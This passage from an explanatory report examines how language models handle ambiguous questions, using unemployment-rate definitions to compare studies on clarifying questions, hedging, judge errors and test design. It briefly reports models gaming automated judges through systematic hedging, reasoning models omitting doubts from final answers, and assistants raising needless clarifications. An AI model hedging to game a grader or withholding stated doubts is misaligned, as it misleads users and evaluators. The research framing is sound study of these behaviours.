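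A reply can have both faults, as in "Unemployment is around 4.3%, although measures differ."

### What models notice and what they ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested whether models notice ambiguity and whether they act on it. It sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, the collection of Google searches. Of these, 575 were labeled ambiguous and 425 clear. Ten models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table shows six of the models.

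| Model | Judged ambiguous questions to be ambiguous | Judged clear questions to be ambiguous | Asked for clarification when answering ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |

Eight of the ten models recognized between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions. When they answered the same questions, at most about 5% of each model's responses were requests for clarification. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognize the ambiguity but don't show it.

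The second column of figures suggests that the models are worse at recognizing ambiguity than this. Qwen2.5-14B called 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so its judgments barely distinguish the two. GPT-4o called 65% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, although annotators had written those to have a single answer. The prompt may partly explain this, because its definition of an ambiguous question included any that could refer to different time periods or contexts, and almost any question could. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since Tang and colleagues found mistakes in AmbigQA's list of readings.

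Models asked even less when they also received Wikipedia passages about the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost stopped asking. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9% to 2.4% on ambiguous questions and from 5.4% to 0.5% on clear ones, so it became more selective. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question is answerable. An assistant that searches the web and finds a page headlined "Unemployment at 4.3%" could likewise repeat the figure without mentioning that unemployment has more than one definition.

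The models also explained why they thought a question was ambiguous. Compared with people, they too often cited a name shared by several people or things, and far too rarely cited scope, or how much the question covers. The scope is unclear in a question about where fighting took place in the First World War, for example, because the answer could be continents, fronts or single battles. The choice between the U-3 and U-6 unemployment rates is closest to this category, because it depends on which people to count. The models were therefore weak on a kind of ambiguity that is common in rates and totals.

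### Newer models

Su and Cardie's models were already old when the study came out. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested newer models on a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the model has to pick it out from 24 similar pieces. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. Nearly all the questions were specific and named the pieces the model might be confusing.

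The researchers then made the task harder in two ways. When they made the person's instructions vaguer, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 became much less likely to place a piece. When they instead added pieces that looked like the right one, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 percentage points per step, but the models were no less likely to place one, and their reported uncertainty hardly rose. The question "What is the US unemployment rate?" resembles the second case because its wording is precise but several measures fit it.

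Agents ask more often when they are about to change something. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models that used software tools to carry out instructions, some of which were ambiguous. In 495 runs with ambiguous instructions, the agents asked before changing anything 57% of the time and made a change first in 39%. On clear tasks, the agents asked an unnecessary question in 3% to 17% of runs, depending on the model.

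None of these tests uses rival definitions of a measure. The closest result for a 2026 model is from Dutta and colleagues' simulated conversations, in which GPT-5.4 made wrong assumptions much more often than it asked unnecessary questions, until it was instructed to ask.

### How often people ask

People also ask less often than one might expect. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 conversations in which one person told another what to build in Minecraft. Builders often asked about missing details, such as the color of the blocks, but hardly ever about what an unclear phrase meant. In 16 cases, a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to more than one object. The builders didn't ask for clarification at the time in any of these cases, while the model Llama 3.3 70B asked in five. Unlike the builders, the model had been instructed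 to ask if anything was unclear.

Builders tended to guess, place the blocks and ask "like that?" The other person could then see and correct a wrong guess. A user who reads "4.3%" can check the assistant's guess only if the assistant also states who is counted in the rate.

### Scores that overlook a stated assumption

Su and Cardie had GPT-5 nano label each reply as a refusal, a clarifying question, an answer, or "only answered", meaning an answer with no refusal or question. They had no label for replies that stated an assumption or answered under more than one reading.

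*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a broader standard. It combines 20 datasets containing questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, for example because they have a false premise or lack details. A reply to an ambiguous question passes if it acknowledges the ambiguity, even if it then answers each reading. A single answer with no disclaimer about the ambiguity fails.

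Applied to "What is the US unemployment rate?", the two sets of instructions would probably give these results:

| Reply | Su and Cardie | AbstentionBench |
|---|---|---|
| "4.3%." | Only answered | Fail |
| "4.3%, counting people who have no job and are looking for one." | Only answered | Unclear |
| "4.3% officially, or 8.1% with part-timers who want full-time work and people who have stopped looking." | Only answered | Pass |
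| "About 4.3%, though figures vary by definition." | Only answered | Pass |
| "Do you want the official rate or the broader one?" | Clarifying question | Pass |

Su and Cardie's study therefore measures how rarely models ask, but it can't show how often they mention a definition. AbstentionBench gives credit for answering under several readings, but also for a vague warning with no information about the 8.1%.

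Automated judges also make mistakes. The judge in AbstentionBench, a small Llama model, correctly judged 88% of a sample that people had labeled. Its input also showed whether the model was supposed to abstain, which may have influenced its decisions. In Su and Cardie's results for GPT-4.1 on clear questions, the study's judge found an answer in 99.5% of replies and no refusals or clarifying questions, so 99.5% should count as "only answered". The judge gave that label to only 93.4%. This six-point gap is larger than any rate of clarifying questions in the study.

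### Why training can produce both faults

Developers often train assistants on raters' preferences between possible replies to a conversation. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this discourages clarifying questions, because raters see only the next reply. A complete answer looks better than a question if the rater can't see what the question leads to.

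To test this, they simulated the rest of the conversation. Suppose ten users ask for the unemployment rate. Seven want the official rate, and three want the broader one. Answering with the official rate, "4.3%", satisfies seven of them. Asking a clarifying question satisfies all ten once they reply and get the right figure, so the simulated raters prefer it.

Three small models scored 4–5% higher at giving users the answers they wanted when trained on such preferences instead of standard ones. They were also 3% more accurate at deciding when to ask. These improvements support the explanation, but they are modest and come from simulated users.

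The method itself is also biased toward asking. It ranks replies by how many users get the answer they wanted, and considers the extra turn only to break ties, in favor of the direct answer. A question that satisfies all ten users therefore ranks above a direct answer that satisfies nine, although it delays those nine unnecessarily. The models could only ask a question or give a single answer, so they couldn't learn to give both rates at once, which would satisfy all ten users without a second turn.

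Another possible cause is a reward for direct answers. When a program scores a model's answers to math problems, the model earns a reward for the right number but nothing for asking a question. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3, an openly released model, after successive stages of training. The earlier stages mostly made the model better at recognizing when not to answer directly, except when the context was missing key details. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, made the model worse at this.

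Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their written reasoning often included doubts that their final answers left out. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved the results, so the models had some ability to abstain that they weren't using.

Reasoning is probably not the problem. In Madge and colleagues' tests, models that reasoned tended to ask more questions, and in the puzzle study GPT-5 asked almost five times as often as GPT-4.1. What a model is rewarded for in training may matter more. Saparina and Lapata, for instance, trained a model to give several answers by rewarding it for finding every interpretation.

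Rewards for caution, by contrast, push a model toward vague hedges. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a confident right answer, 0.8 for a hedged right one, −0.5 for a hedged wrong one and −1 for a confident wrong one. If 30% of users mean a different definition and the grader marks the answers they get as wrong, a confident "4.3%" scores 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.40 on average. "About 4.3%, though figures vary" scores slightly more, 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.41, although the hedge doesn't help anyone find the right figure.

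*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, penalizes excessive hedging because a model could otherwise game the automated judge by hedging systematically. Each uncertain phrase beyond an allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it to 61% of its original value. The allowance is larger for longer descriptions because they have more room for genuine uncertainty. The penalty shows that the developers took the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often models hedged to raise their scores.

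Evidence from preference data is weaker. In a control dataset in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the preferred replies contained 6.05 hedge words on average and the rejected ones 4.43. But the preferred replies were also longer, which explains most of the difference. Per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), the preferred replies contained 4.4 hedge words and the rejected ones 4.1. Of the paper's two evaluation sets, one had more hedges in the preferred replies and the other had fewer.

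There is also evidence that models hedge too little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how models communicate risk, cites research showing that they tend to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty, and that they are less likely to explain a probability when the situation is severe or the user sounds anxious. If models treat definitions the same way, they will be more likely to leave them out when a mistake would do the most harm.

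### How hedges affect readers

Poelitz and colleagues also tested how hedges affect people. They had 210 participants read conversations from the puzzle task and judge whether the AI had placed the right piece. In most versions, participants couldn't see the board. With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements and couldn't distinguish them from the right ones. In another version, the messages described each piece precisely and expressed doubt about roughly half of the wrong placements. People accepted 36% of the wrong placements in that version and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

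The researchers could place those hedges accurately because they knew which pieces were wrong. When they placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which was a poor guide to its errors, people became more doubtful but didn't make better decisions. Adding a warning to every number would probably have much the same effect.

It also matters whether a caveat is specific. *Generics in science communication* compared general statements of scientific conclusions with versions that used the past tense or hedges such as "might". Readers thought the past-tense and hedged versions both applied less widely than the general statements, but found the hedged versions slightly less credible and the past-tense versions slightly more credible. The past tense limits a claim to what a study found without casting doubt on it, much as a definition limits what a number covers without casting doubt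 on the number.

Admitting a specific limitation can increase trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which students read news articles about cancer research and rated scientists as more trustworthy when the scientists pointed out the limitations of their own work.

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) cites research in which expressing uncertainty about numbers lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was put in words rather than as a numerical range. When a term has two definitions, giving the figure for each is as precise as giving a range.

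Ratings of trust are a poor measure of how people behave. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that showed 26 people the evidence behind a model's claims. Participants reported less trust in the model but relied on it about as much as before. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with everyday decisions, clarifying questions did not change people's general trust, but people accepted more of the faulty recommendations. Of the 180 participants, 143 had said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI.

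In a pilot study for that experiment, only six of 21 people noticed a recommendation that broke a stated requirement, and only one noticed a factual error that contradicted the source provided. A figure that uses the wrong definition may contradict neither the request nor the source, so people probably notice it even less often.

### One meaning for many users

A silent assumption may also do harm beyond the individual user. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes cases in which a term has several legitimate meanings and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion that people would otherwise have had. For example, a manager might ask which job applicant is the most "qualified", which could refer to productivity, leadership or teamwork. If the model picks one of these meanings without saying so and names an applicant, the manager may mistake its choice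 for an objective assessment.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model's choice of definition differs from one made by a person or institution because the same system answers so many people, who tend to treat its reply as final. A court or an agency usually explains its decision and lets people challenge it, but a chat reply has no such procedure. A model's choice can also become fixed in later work. If researchers use a model to label posts as "toxic", other studies may treat those labels, and the definition behind them, as fact.

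Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful, and they don't measure how much harm this causes. Other studies support parts of the argument. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), three models left the meaning open in only nine of 72 replies about ambiguous social situations. The sample is small, and interpreting a friend's puzzling remark is very different from interpreting a statistic.

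There is also some evidence that people adopt a model's choices. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned preferences to AI agents that were helping expert analysts. When the analysts made choices such as which outcome measure to use or which population to study, they matched their agent's preference 86% of the time. This overstates the agents' influence, because some analysts would have made the same choice anyway. For example, if analysts would otherwise have split evenly between two options, half would have matched the agent by chance.

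Even so, an influence of that size could hide a definition. Suppose 1,000 analysts are studying a fund's trading volume, which rose in dollars and fell in shares. Normally, they would split evenly between the two measures. If they all use an assistant that favors dollars, and 86% follow it, 140 will report the fall instead of 500. Assistants don't always favor the same definition. The Opus agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment mostly chose dollars, while the Sonnet agents split evenly. But in Huang and colleagues' experiment, every AI run used a trend line, while the human teams were divided.

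The argument is weaker for measures with a standard definition. News reports and politicians' claims about unemployment are comparable because most of them use U-3. The Bureau of Labor Statistics chose that measure openly and publishes the alternatives, so people can disagree with the choice. An assistant can preserve most of that openness by saying whom the rate counts. No agency defines "qualified", so the assistant has no standard definition to use and has more reason to explain its choice or ask the manager. For statistics, the main lesson is that an assistant should name the definition when other people will reuse the result.

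### A test for both faults

A useful test has to include questions where the assistant should say nothing. It can group questions in threes:

| Question | Answer | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Did US unemployment go up over the year to May 2026?" | No under U-3, yes under U-6 | Mention the definition or ask |
| "Did the official US unemployment rate go up over the year to May 2026?" | No | Just answer |
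| "Was US unemployment above 10% in May 2026?" | No under all six measures | Just answer |

The second question tests whether the assistant notices that the user has already chosen a definition, and the third tests whether it compares the answers. An assistant that explains U-3 and U-6 whenever the word "unemployment" appears gets the first question right but fails the third.

The tester can write the first two questions by starting with the clear one and removing the words that specify the definition. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a prompt for doing this automatically. The prompt tells a language model to find the phrase that limits a question to one answer, such as a year, a place or a metric, and to write an ambiguous version with as few other changes as possible. The tester still has to work out the answer under each reading, because removing the phrase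 may not change the answer. At least two people should then use those answers and a likely reason for asking to decide whether the difference would matter.

Scoring should use separate labels for a silent answer, a stated assumption, an answer that covers multiple readings, a clarifying question and a general warning. If the ambiguity is material, a silent answer or a general warning is a miss. On the other two questions, any definition or clarifying question is a false alarm. General warnings on those questions need their own count because they waste time without clarifying anything. An ordinary hedging rubric won't separate these response types. The one in *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts any caveat that qualifies a position, which could include a stated assumption such as "counting only people looking for work".

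The scorer also has to check that the clarification addresses the right ambiguity. A note about seasonal adjustment doesn't help with the first question, so it still counts as a miss. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) notes that recognizing an important choice and asking a good question about it are separate challenges.

An automated judge shouldn't see which reply the tester expects. The tester should also compare the judge's labels with people's labels for each kind of reply. A judge that wrongly finds a clarifying question in 5% of replies can't reliably measure how often the assistant asks one if the true rate is 1%.

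One strict score is the share of groups in which the assistant handles all three questions correctly. An assistant that always mentions definitions, or never does, scores zero. One that mentions them at random with probability q gets a whole group right with probability q(1 − q)², which peaks at about 15% when q is one-third.

### An example with 1,000 questions

Groups of three are good for diagnosing faults, but they contain far more material ambiguity than most conversations. To estimate how an assistant will perform in use, the tester also needs a realistic mix. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are materially ambiguous, and two assistants respond as follows:

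| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks up on the 100 materially ambiguous questions | 5 | 80 |
| Misses | 95 | 20 |
| Speaks up on the other 900 questions (false alarms) | 9 | 360 |
| Share of its clarifications that are false alarms | 64% | 82% |

B catches 80% of the material ambiguities, but more than four out of five of its clarifications are unnecessary. A test with equal numbers of questions with and without a material ambiguity would understate this problem. With 100 of each, B would clarify a term in 80 of the first group and 40 of the second, so only a third of its clarifications would be unnecessary.

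Overall accuracy is also misleading. A makes the right decision on 896 questions and B on 620. An assistant that never mentions a definition is right on 900, so it would beat both.

To compare the assistants fairly, the tester has to consider the time each clarification saves or wastes. Suppose all 100 ambiguous questions are like the memo example, in which 30% of users want the less common figure and an unnoticed mistake wastes 20 minutes. When the ambiguity is material, a sentence stating the definition saves 3.99 minutes on average and a clarifying question saves 6. Whether or not it is material, the sentence takes 0.1 minutes to read and the question takes 1 minute. The table shows the total minutes users save compared with an assistant that never clarifies.

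| How the assistant speaks up | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| States the definition | 19 | 275 |
| Asks a clarifying question | 16 | 40 |

B is far better if it states definitions, despite its many false alarms. If it asks questions instead, most of the benefit disappears because 360 users have to answer an unnecessary question.

The result also depends on how serious the mistakes are. If an unnoticed mistake wastes two minutes instead of 20, B's stated definitions take 27 minutes more than they save, and A's save about as much time as they take. B's users may also learn to skip its notes. If a note alerts only 10% of the users it is meant for, instead of 70%, B saves at most 46 minutes in the original example, even if skipping a note takes no time.

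A developer might try to fix silent assumptions by having a model speak up whenever it judges a question ambiguous. If 100 of 1,000 questions were materially ambiguous, a model with the rates Su and Cardie measured for GPT-4o would speak up on about 80 of those 100 and 557 of the other 900, so 87% of its clarifications would be false alarms. To make half of its clarifications useful while still catching 80 ambiguities, it would have to cut its false alarms from 557 to 80.
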